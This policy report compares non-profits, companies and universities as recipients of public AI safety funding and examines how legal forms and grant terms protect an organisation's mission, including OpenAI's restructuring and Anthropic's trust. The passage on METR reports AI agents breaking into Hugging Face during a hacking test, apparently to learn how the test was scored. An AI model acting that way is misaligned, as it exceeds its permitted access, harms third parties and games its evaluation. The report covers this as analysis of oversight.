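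A non-profit's main financial advantage is that American donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. At a tax rate of 37%, this lets a donor give about 59% more at the same personal cost. Manifund thinks an extra 10% chance of growing tenfold as a company is worth more than that, and on a simple average it is right, since such a chance raises expected size by 90%. But governments get no tax deduction for their grants, so this trade-off hardly matters to them. A safety company could also grow tenfold by selling something that does little for safety.

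Supporters of companies also say that customers correct bad ideas. If a monitoring tool doesn't work, customers stop paying for it, perhaps within days, whereas a grant-funded researcher can spend years on the wrong problem. Critics reply that a sale shows only that the product solves the customer's own problem. A bank will complain if its monitor raises too many false alarms, but it is unlikely to ask whether the monitor would still work on a much more capable AI system.

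The critics worry mainly about mission drift, in which an organisation gradually moves away from its purpose towards whatever its customers, investors or donors reward. One company might launch a product to fund its research, then move its best researchers to the product because the company would fail without it. Another might set out to test the most capable AI models but find that few developers build them and that far more customers want tests for ordinary applications. Each decision can look sensible at the time, which makes the drift hard to notice from inside.

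The third argument for companies is that their products reach the AI systems people use. A monitor built into a coding tool can protect users who never read safety papers. This is plausible, but there is little public research on how well such products work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found only four papers on moderation and filtering in its large database of AI research.

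Manifund accepts that non-profits are a better fit for research meant for publication, and for watchdogs, which probably shouldn't take money from the AI companies they watch.

### Why Apollo Research became a company

Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deception, has been both a non-profit and a company. It started in 2023 as a project of Rethink Priorities, an American non-profit that could receive tax-deductible donations on its behalf. In a funding appeal that summer, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, it said it planned to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) within a year so that it could grow faster and draw on more kinds of funder.

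According to the appeal, Apollo had received about $1.5 million, roughly two-thirds of its funds, from Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder. Another institution had given about $500,000, and everyone else had given less than $200,000 in total. Apollo thought it could make good use of $5–7 million in its first year.

Pay was one reason Apollo wanted more funding. A new researcher would cost it $150,000–250,000 a year, including computing and overheads, while a software engineer at Anthropic's London office earned £250,000–420,000, excluding shares. Apollo estimated that large AI developers paid two to ten times as much as it did. On that estimate, a researcher who chose Apollo over a large developer would give up 50–90% of their potential pay, far more than the 20–30% that biologists seem willing to give up for academic freedom.

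Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a further grant of $2,178,700. Even so, Apollo Research (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC). It said demand for its research and tests was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a non-profit. It raised money from private investors and set up a separate team to build safety products, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents. It still expects philanthropy to pay for its governance work and part of its research.

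Apollo took some precautions. It bought intellectual property from the non-profit at a price set by an outside valuer. It also reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. It will add a second such seat if the board grows to six. For now, the other two directors could outvote the mission director if decisions need only a simple majority.

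Apollo's experience supports the argument about money, because it concluded that it could not grow enough as a non-profit despite a good reputation and enthusiastic donors. It is too early to know whether the critics are right about drift. Monitoring coding agents fits Apollo's research and businesses will buy it, so Apollo may not yet have had to choose between its research and what sells. A harder test would come if monitoring ordinary agents became much more profitable than studying deception in the most capable models.

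The funding Apollo disclosed in these accounts was philanthropic or private, so its history can't show how a non-profit with steady public funding would have behaved.

Luthien, a younger safety group, is making the same change for more practical reasons. It joined a start-up programme that accepts only for-profit organisations. It was still waiting for the American tax authorities to approve its charitable status, and it found that grants moved more slowly than the market for coding agents. Some groups may therefore become companies because the money arrives sooner. Public funders could counter this, for example by deciding faster and paying non-profits in advance.

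### Bengio's case for publicly funded non-profits

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) argues that several democracies should set up a network of independent non-profit laboratories, with governments paying most of the cost. This is almost the opposite of what Apollo did. The laboratories would build defensive AI to protect people from "rogue" AI, meaning dangerous systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended those goals.

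Bengio accepts that a company could probably raise money faster, but he objects that its investors would expect growing revenue and market share. The company would then have a reason to keep important discoveries from its rivals, which would slow work on defences and might leave one laboratory with far more power than the rest. It might also choose a riskier design because that design would sell better. For example, Bengio thinks an AI system that can't act on its own is safer, but it has fewer commercial uses.

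He is also wary of government money, because a government might want to use the laboratories' discoveries to gain a military or economic advantage, or against its political opponents at home. He therefore wants the countries to agree on common rules and the laboratories to remain independent of any one government.

Like ARIA's planned host for TA2, these laboratories would keep much of their work secret, because attackers could get around a defence more easily if they could read about it. In comments to an American advisory body, Bengio described the laboratories as similar to academic ones, except that they would do classified work and share it only within the network.

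Bengio was right that companies would want to sell AI agents that act with little supervision. These agents are now common enough for Apollo to build a business on monitoring them. This doesn't prove that non-profits would have produced a safer alternative. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio later founded, is trying to produce one with support from AISI's Alignment Project. But LawZero is one organisation, not a network, and the Alignment Project's backers include OpenAI. The independence Bengio wanted is therefore hard to achieve even when a government runs the competition.

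Bengio wants the defensive systems to be more intelligent than the rogue ones. This would be extremely expensive, because the laboratories would have to keep up with the richest AI companies. If they relied on those companies for models or computing power instead, the companies could withdraw their help, just as a parent company could from the affiliated non-profits that ARIA was prepared to fund.

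Non-profits have no investors, but they can still face outside pressure because they may depend on one donor for most of their money, as Apollo did in 2023. Defenders of non-profits reply that safety donors at least want to reduce the risks from AI, while most customers want a useful product. This seems right, but it means the quality of a non-profit's work is limited by its donors' judgement.

### What companies and universities publish

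Strauss and colleagues made the most direct comparison of companies and universities. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. With the help of an AI model, they identified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, and sorted them by topic. They divided credit for each paper and its citations among the authors' institutions, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received half.

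After this adjustment, the universities had 3,578 papers on generative AI, averaging 22 citations each, and the companies had 1,527, averaging 78. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities.

Citations measure attention better than they measure quality. A paper about how a company trained a famous chatbot will attract citations from people who want to study the chatbot, however good the research is. The data also omit about 13,000 citations of one OpenAI paper, so the companies' true lead is probably larger. Strauss and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the study in 2026.

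The topics are more informative for a funder. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words linked to particular risks. Dividing their counts by each group's total output gives the last two columns of this table:

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
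| Misinformation and spam | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditing and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Relative to their output, companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, but about misinformation only a third as often. This fits both sides of the argument about customers, since people who pay for a chatbot notice its mistakes, while the victims of AI-written spam are mostly not the developer's customers. The numbers are small, though, and a keyword search will miss papers that use other words.

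These risks appeared in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Strauss and colleagues criticise companies for concentrating on aligning and testing models before release, and blame both commercial incentives and a preoccupation with extreme future risks. But a count of topics can't settle whose priorities are better, because someone who believes the worst dangers will come from future models could conclude from the same figures that the companies are right.

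Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for gaps that public or philanthropic money might fill. They found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about training models with human feedback and 24% about interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model. They picked out three neglected areas in which they did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to work:

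- "Model organisms" are AI systems that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it. The companies had published one paper on them.
- Multi-agent safety deals with the risks that arise when AI systems interact. There were no papers.
- Safety by design aims to build systems that are safe from the start, for example with mathematical proofs. There were two papers.

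ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme fits the last of these gaps well. The prediction about model organisms looks less reliable, because Anthropic has since released further work on them. A funder that chooses topics based on whether companies already cover them will need to check again every year or two.

According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, safety research as a whole rose from 0.3% of papers at three major AI conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

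### What companies leave out

Counts of papers leave out work that companies don't publish, and there are signs that companies are withholding more. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, which may be partly deliberate. At five AI conferences, the share of papers with an industry author has dropped since peaking between 2018 and 2021, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026).

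The same study found that the remaining industry papers document their methods better than earlier ones did. Companies may have become more open, or they may now publish mainly when the code and data no longer give them an advantage. In the second case, papers would be better documented even as companies became more secretive about their other work.

Companies may no longer need conferences to get noticed. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of papers funded by industry grew from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020 and has since declined slightly, while other researchers have paid these papers more attention.

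Some reasons for not publishing are good. Delaney and colleagues point out that details of a defence can help people defeat it, and that a result may have implications for national security. Companies may also want to keep a commercial advantage, or not have time to write a paper.

Selective publication by companies is more worrying. A company can report the safety methods that worked and leave out the ones that failed, so that every paper is true but the overall picture is too reassuring. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes this practice in the tobacco industry and warns that outsiders can rarely detect it without access to internal records. A university researcher can also leave a failed experiment unpublished, but usually has no product to protect.

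Publication counts can be a misleading measure of how much of companies' research is about safety. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* (Finke, 2026) used an AI model to classify the titles of 59 publications from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 from Google DeepMind. Anthropic's share of safety work appeared to fall sharply, but a reader pointed out that Finke had not included a separate website where Anthropic posts much of its safety research. Another reader noted that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. If so, safety makes up a larger share of their publications than of all the research they do.

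### How independent are universities?

University researchers can choose their own questions, train students, and publish without asking a product team. But many of them work closely with companies.

*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) identified the authors' institutions for 23,341 of 33,061 AI preprints (papers released before peer review) from 2024. About 64% of the 23,341 had only academic authors, 27% had both academic and industry authors, and 8% had only industry authors. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that 27.65% of language processing papers from 2000 to 2024 had at least one industry author, but only 2.68% had industry authors alone. Most industry research in that field therefore also had academic authors.

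Such partnerships may not change the research much. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that, at two leading conferences, academics were usually the first authors of joint papers, and that the content of these papers differed little from that of purely academic ones. However, papers on similar topics can still differ in how frankly they report bad news, and Strauss and colleagues say that companies often give academics access to their systems only if the company can approve any publications. None of these three studies covers safety research separately.

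### Computing power and access to models

Universities also have much less computing power than AI companies. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "compute divide", in which success at leading AI conferences is correlated with access to large amounts of specialised hardware. It gives no figure for the gap.

A company's safety researchers can use the same computers as its commercial services. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that one leading developer spent at least 73% of its computing budget on things other than serving paying customers. By comparison, the Alignment Project's computing credits are worth up to £5 million, or about £83,000 for each of its 60 projects if divided equally.

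How much this matters depends on the topic. Delaney and colleagues think interpretability suits universities because researchers can improve its methods on smaller models. One of Apollo's early donors also thought a small group could make progress on interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities without huge amounts of computing power. But studying how the newest model behaves during training requires access to that model, which only its developer has.

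Access could become harder for outside researchers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers whether companies would release AI models that can do AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models for internal use and only 20% expected a public release. The sample is small, but if those who expect internal use are right, outside researchers will need a developer's permission to study some of the most important systems.

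A company may find it no easier than a non-profit to get that permission. In 2023, one of Apollo's donors, Evan Hubinger, worried that a small laboratory would struggle to get access to the latest models, and that people might do more good on large developers' safety teams. Yet Apollo was already testing leading developers' models before it became a company, presumably because its reputation and expertise mattered more than its legal form.

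In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. In September, Apollo Research argued that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like those behind the incident, because they arose much earlier in development. Apollo now wants developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as employees. Apollo would probably gain business from this, but a non-profit or university could make the same argument.

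### METR and Irregular

METR, a non-profit that measures AI systems' abilities, published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026. It found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently in large part to learn how the test was scored. That year, reports linked Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, to misconfigured tests involving Meta and Google.

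The two organisations were doing different jobs, so comparing them does not show that companies are more likely than non-profits to cause accidents. METR was explaining an incident after it had happened, while live tests of hacking abilities can cause accidents whoever runs them. Being named in a report also does not prove that an organisation made the mistake, since the test's designer, the developer and the operator of the computer network could each have contributed.

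A fair comparison would need to include the tests that went well. An organisation with two accidents in 500 tests has a much better record than one with a single accident in ten, although it may get twice as much bad publicity. The comparison would also need to be between tests of similar difficulty, and no such figures seem to be public.

The two cases are even weaker evidence about public funding. Manifund lists METR as an example of an organisation with government contracts, but that doesn't mean public money paid for this investigation. There is also no clear evidence that public money paid for Irregular's tests.

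METR's report shows that a non-profit can produce a detailed public account of a developer's failure. METR needed information about what OpenAI's agents had done to write it, which gave OpenAI some control over what an outsider could learn. A university or a company would have needed the same information.

### Could public money for safety speed up more powerful AI?

Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable or easier to sell. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots far more helpful. Delaney and colleagues think there is no clear line between safety and capabilities research.

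An organisation's form can affect what happens to such a discovery. A developer can use it in its next model and keep it from rivals. A university would normally publish it, so every developer, including the least careful, could use it. A non-profit or a small company that builds no large models has less direct use for it and could withhold it.

In 2023, when it was still a non-profit, Apollo told donors that it would find it hard to turn into an AI developer because it did not train models, and that it had a policy of holding back dangerous results. Apollo has since become a public benefit corporation, but this has not weakened its argument about not training models. The important difference here is between organisations that build the most capable models and those that don't, and there are companies in both groups.

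Another risk of paying a large developer for safety research is that the public money may replace the developer's own. Gan uses a model in which a developer gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Suppose it has 100 units of computing power and a government pays for one more, for safety research. If the developer adds this to its existing work, safety rises from five units to six. But it could also move one of its own units from safety to capability research, which would keep safety at five units and raise capability research from 50 to 51. On Gan's assumption that research speed depends on the square root of computing power, capability research would go about 1% faster.

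A funder could require the developer to show that the safety research is additional to what it would have done anyway, as AISI's Challenge Fund required of universities and non-profits. This is hard to check inside a company that can freely move computing power between projects. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and notes that outsiders may struggle to tell safety research from capability research.

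Independent organisations can have the same effect on a smaller scale. If a publicly funded university builds a free test that a developer would otherwise have paid for, the developer can spend the savings on capabilities. However, other developers and regulators can also use the test, so the public still benefits from the spending.

Participants in the forum debate also disagree about whether safety research indirectly speeds up AI development. Some fear that better safety methods will make developers feel able to move faster. Others think that money and rivalry between countries drive the race, and that it would happen with or without better safety research. If the first group is right, good safety research would carry this risk whoever did it, so giving the grant to a university instead of a company would do little to reduce it.

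## Does a charitable or public-benefit legal form hold an organisation to its mission?

A charitable legal form is fairly good at keeping money and property out of private hands, but much less good at holding an organisation to the work its founders intended. A public benefit corporation (PBC) gives weaker protection, because its shareholders can take profits and vote to change its purpose, and hardly anyone else can sue to enforce that purpose. The biggest test so far is OpenAI, which began as a charity that now controls one of the world's most valuable companies.

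### How the law enforces each form

| | What its leaders must do | Who can go to court about it | How its purpose can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English charity | Pursue its charitable purposes | The Attorney General, the Charity Commission, trustees, and people with a particular interest in the charity | A vote, plus the Commission's consent in most cases |
| Community interest company (CIC) | Benefit the community | The CIC regulator, and members or directors under company law | A vote, plus the regulator's approval |
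| English university | Pursue education, research and its other charitable purposes | Mostly as for other charities, with the Office for Students as main regulator | Depends on its founding document |
| American charity | Pursue its charitable purposes | The state attorney general and the charity's own directors, but rarely donors | A vote, often with notice to the attorney general |
| Delaware PBC | Balance profit, the people it affects and its stated public benefit | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The directors and a majority of the voting shares |

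Under the *Charities Act 2011*, the Charity Commission can open an inquiry, freeze a charity's bank accounts, remove trustees and install a temporary manager. But the Act stops it from running a charity itself, so it won't overrule trustees just for choosing an uninteresting research project. Courts also tend to leave trustees alone if they acted honestly and within the charity's purposes.

A funder that thinks a charity has abandoned its purposes might not be able to sue over this. Anyone suing over how a charity is run needs a particular interest in it and normally the Charity Commission's permission. Giving a grant doesn't obviously create such an interest, although the funder can still sue over a breach of its own grant agreement.

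Charity law is stricter about property. A charitable company that stops being a charity must still use what people gave it for charitable purposes, so its directors can't convert the company and keep the donations for themselves.

CICs are regulated more lightly. They only have to do things that a reasonable person might think benefit the community, and those with shareholders can pay out up to 35% of their profits as dividends. The regulator can remove directors or sue in the company's name, but under the 2004 Act that created CICs, it may use such powers only as far as necessary to maintain confidence in them. The form is hard to leave, though, because a CIC can become a charity but never an ordinary company.

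The asset lock stops a CIC from giving its assets to private owners but not from selling them at full market price, and this gap matters for research. Suppose a CIC has built a test for deception in AI systems, and a large developer offers £2 million for it, a price an independent valuer considers fair. The CIC may sell, and if the developer then keeps the test to itself, other developers lose access to it. The CIC would still have to use the £2 million to benefit the community. Charities can generally sell their assets on the same basis.

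The Charity Commission can open an inquiry into an exempt university only if the Office for Students asks it to. The Office can fine a university or remove it from the official register, but it mostly regulates teaching, finances and governance. Many older universities need approval from the Privy Council, which advises the monarch, to change their royal charters. None of these controls would stop a university from closing its safety centre and spending the money on an unrelated subject. American private universities are usually charities too, while public ones are accountable to their state.

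In the United States, state attorneys general have most of the powers that the Charity Commission has in England. They can investigate a charity, ask a court to remove its directors, and recover misused assets. The federal tax authority can also withdraw a charity's tax exemption. Donors usually can't sue just because they gave money. However, California's *Corporations Code* allows someone with a contractual interest in a charity's assets to sue over a breach of charitable trust. A funder could try to include such an interest in its contract with the charity.

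### Why a PBC's duty is hard to enforce

No regulator checks whether a Delaware public benefit corporation pursues its public purpose. Shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance interests, but only if, alone or together, they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The directors owe no such duty to the public. They must report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but the law doesn't require an outside check of the report.

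The threshold is not very high for a small start-up. A funder that spent £300,000 on 3% of a safety company worth £10 million could sue, but a £300,000 grant would not give it that right. Hardly anyone qualifies in a giant unlisted company. A 2% stake in OpenAI would cost about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation in CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

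Even shareholders who qualify to sue would probably struggle to win, because the law protects directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would approve their decision. In practice, PBC status allows directors to put the public first more than it requires them to.

That permission can still be valuable. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors could not have refused a price as high as the one Elon Musk paid in 2022, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the site. The directors of a PBC could have considered whether he was suitable.

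A PBC's purpose isn't permanent either. Since 2020, the directors and a simple majority of the voting shares have been able to turn a PBC into an ordinary company, and they can also reword its purpose. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 certificate committed the company to developing AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. No outsider had to agree to that change, though it looks harmless and might even be an improvement.

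### OpenAI as a charity

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit. Its founding certificate ruled out private gain and said OpenAI would seek to release its technology openly "when applicable", which left the directors to decide when to do so.

AI research soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that the non-profit controlled. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit.

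In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The board's legal authority was never seriously in doubt, but it was of little use once nearly all the staff were prepared to leave.

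### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC in which the non-profit would own shares but no longer have control. In May 2025, it decided that the non-profit would keep control, after talks with the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

OpenAI's revised restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, then worth about $130 billion. The foundation will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' profits.

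The attorneys general did not exactly approve the deal. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The main conditions were:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
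- The foundation's safety and security committee can stop the company from releasing a model. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors had to be people who did not also serve on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

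The rule on safety decisions is much stricter than ordinary PBC law, which would let directors weigh safety against profit. It shows that an outside body can get stronger protection than the standard legal form provides if the company needs that body's cooperation.

### Did the law protect OpenAI's mission?

Those who think OpenAI's legal form held it to its mission can point to the plan it dropped. Without the attorneys general, the non-profit would probably have lost control of the company. Instead it can choose the directors and stop a dangerous release. It is also richer than any AI safety charity could hope to become through donations. Two law professors testified at Musk's trial that the for-profit arm had created about $200 billion in value for the non-profit, according to CBS News.

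Critics point out that under OpenAI's original caps, someone who invested $10 million at the start could take out at most $1 billion, and the non-profit would get any excess. Now the investor's gains have no limit, and the foundation gets only its share. If advanced AI turns out to be as profitable as OpenAI's founders expected, the foundation could be giving up far more than it received.

The foundation's control may also be weaker than it sounds. When the new structure began, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. Two separate directors can raise concerns but can't outvote the others. Caution could also cost the foundation a lot of money. If delaying a model cut the share price by 10%, a $130 billion stake would lose $13 billion.

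Much of the disagreement is about whether the mission of OpenAI's charity was to capture wealth from AI and spend it on good causes, or to keep decisions about powerful AI away from people who profit from them. The charity has done very well at the first, but charity law has done less to achieve the second. The attorneys general had real bargaining power when OpenAI wanted to restructure. They are less likely to notice if the safety committee is too lenient about a single model, and the public can't sue in their place.

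### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024. He claimed that its leaders had broken their promise to run it as a charity and enriched themselves. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, a reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

Musk lost on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late. After a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury reached that verdict in less than two hours, and the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. The Free Press Journal gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off for the first of Musk's claims as August 2021. Musk argued that he had not understood the full extent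 of the change until 2023. OpenAI replied that he had been close enough to its early workings to know much sooner.

The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal. (The appeal that International Business Times reported later in the year is in a separate case about trade secrets, brought by his company xAI.)

A public funder could easily make the same mistake. Mission drift is gradual, so by the time the overall change is obvious, it may be too late to challenge the steps that caused it. California's attorney general has ten years to bring such a case, longer than a donor has, but a funder can't make the attorney general act.

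### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation and has never been a charity. It tries to protect its mission through the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as having no financial interest in the company. The trust owns one special share, which carries no right to profits but lets the trust elect a majority of the board.

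According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post from shortly before the listing, the trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The company also had to notify the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors, but Ortutay explains that it elects only three directly. It nominates the fourth, whom nobody can appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. The founders also control the election of the other three directors, because they have 50.1% of the ordinary vote. In a serious dispute, the trust and the founders might each have three reliable allies on the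 board, with the deciding vote held by a director both sides had accepted. The trust couldn't replace that director on its own. It also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, normally requires an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is exempt because it counts as a "controlled company", given the trust's power over the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the committee. The trust's power has therefore helped the founders gain a say over one of the trust's seats.

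Before the listing, it was unclear how anyone could remove the trust. loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate that let shareholders override the trust without its consent, and suspected that the answer was in the trust agreement, which was not public. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that all seven founders, together with a majority of the voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could together neutralise the trustees in a dispute over whether a new model was safe. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes the two groups together could overrule the trust.

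Getting seven founders to agree is difficult because any one of them can refuse. But they don't need a regulator's consent, whereas an English charity would need the Charity Commission's consent to change its purposes.

Employees might have a strong financial reason to side with the founders. NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees own $232 billion of its shares, an average of about $44 million each. A long delay to a model could cost them a lot. But thezvi notes that employees' special votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity, so the staff with the most votes may care less about the share price than the average suggests.

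Anthropic's listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Ordinary investors can't outvote the founders or the trust, but more of them can now sue over how the directors balance profit and public benefit. An investor needs only $2 million of shares to do so, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83. Under the 2% rule for unlisted companies, an investor would have needed about $22 billion of shares at that price. Most investors are more likely to complain about too little profit than about too little safety, though a charity or a pension fund might be an exception.

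Anthropic's trustees have an advantage over the OpenAI Foundation because they don't lose money when the company delays a model. But OpenAI's shareholders can't vote to abolish the foundation.

### What an asset lock leaves unprotected

An asset lock helps protect a funder against private owners taking what the public paid for. It doesn't make the research good, open or useful. A charity could run careless experiments, keep the results secret for years and maintain software that nobody wants, without any money reaching a private owner.

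An asset lock doesn't stop staff from leaving with what they know, either. Anthropic's founders came largely from OpenAI, and they left while its non-profit still had full control. OpenAI kept its computers, code and models, but its former staff used their knowledge to build one of its main rivals. California, where both companies are based, almost never enforces agreements that stop employees from joining or starting a competitor. English courts enforce some of these restrictions, but usually only for months.

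This matters a lot in AI safety, where a research team's main asset may be what a few researchers know about how to make a model deceive. If they leave to start a company, the charity still owns the tests they published, which anyone can use, but the company employs the people who can build new ones.

### Protections a funder could add

The most direct protection is a veto over changes to the recipient's constitution. British company law lets founders entrench a clause so that changing it takes more than the usual 75% vote. An entrenched clause could require the funder's written consent for any change to the organisation's purposes, its non-profit status or what happens to its assets. But the company's members can still remove the clause if they all agree, so the funder's veto is secure only if the funder, or a body it trusts, is a member.

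A veto over the purposes alone would leave some of the gaps described above. The constitution could also require consent before the organisation:

- sells its main research tools, even at full price, or gives one company an exclusive licence to them;
- changes who appoints or removes board members;
- lets people with a financial stake in an AI developer make up a majority of the board;
- merges, closes, or chooses who receives its assets when it closes.

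These clauses remain in force after the grant ends, which is their main advantage over conditions in a funding agreement. They would have given ARIA a practical way to pursue the permanent non-profit status it wanted for its cancelled TA2 award.

A funder that buys shares in a PBC should hold enough to sue, and keep its stake above 2% as the company issues more. It could also ask the company to adopt the rule that OpenAI accepted, under which directors consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety. A funder of any form of organisation would benefit from advance notice of changes to the organisation's constitution, because it would be less likely to run out of time, as Musk did.

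A government could use a veto to block a sensible change, or demand something unrelated in return for its consent. Bengio's worry that governments would use safety laboratories for their own ends applies here too. Too much government control can also turn a private charity into a public body for accounting purposes. The Office for National Statistics moved England's further education colleges into the public sector in 2022, and they then needed government consent for most commercial borrowing. A research charity in the same position might lose some of the freedom over pay that it needs to compete with AI companies. Giving the veto to an independent charity would reduce both risks, as long as that charity doesn't rely on the same government for its income.

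A funder can realistically ask for such powers only when it is paying for most of a new organisation. The University of Oxford will not rewrite its statutes for a £200,000 grant, and a large AI developer has even less reason to agree. With such recipients, the funder has to rely on the terms of the award, for example a clause that applies if ownership of the company changes.

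## Which terms of an award can secure public benefit?

The most dependable terms, such as a public licence and delivery of the code, take effect while the funder is still paying. Terms that rely on the funder stepping in years later have a much weaker record. For example, American agencies have had the power since 1980 to make the owners of publicly funded inventions license them to others, but by early 2026 no agency had used it.

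AISI and ARIA both publish their standard agreements. AISI's comes from its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and covers only the Alignment Project grants that DSIT funds, so other funders in the project's coalition may set different terms. ARIA has a standard grant for universities and other non-enterprises, and a basic research grant and a research contract for enterprises.

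A team might use a £1 million grant to spend two years building a tool for looking inside AI models. The tool might show, for instance, that a model has recognised that it is being tested. Developers, regulators and other researchers could use it if the terms of the grant allow them to.

### Who owns the tool, and who may use it?

Both funders let the recipient own the intellectual property created during the project (foreground IP). The recipient also keeps any IP it already owned or developed separately (background IP).

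In return, DSIT gets a royalty-free, irrevocable, worldwide licence to copy, publish and sell the material, which it can sub-license. The department could therefore pass the inspection tool to a regulator or a rival company. In British law, a copyright licence also binds anyone who later buys the copyright, unless the buyer had no way of knowing about the licence, so the department has good reason to publicise its rights. AISI told applicants that the agreement is typically not negotiable.

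The licence still has some gaps:

- It is for "supporting other projects". A recipient could argue that this does not cover giving the tool to a company for everyday commercial use.
- It does not cover background IP. If the tool depends on software that the team wrote before the grant, the department can publish the tool but not the software that makes it work. A recipient could exploit this by keeping the cleverest part outside the project.
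- It does not guarantee that the department has a copy. The standard terms require reports, but leave the other outputs to each project's own list. If the code is not on the list, the department may have the right to publish something it never received.

A funder could close the last two gaps by requiring the team to license any background software the tool needs and to deposit working code every few months.

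ARIA asks for much less. Its research contract gives it a licence only for internal, non-commercial use in its own programmes (ARIA, 2024). Its standard grant lets it copy the project's outputs for internal use. Neither agreement would let ARIA give the tool to other developers.

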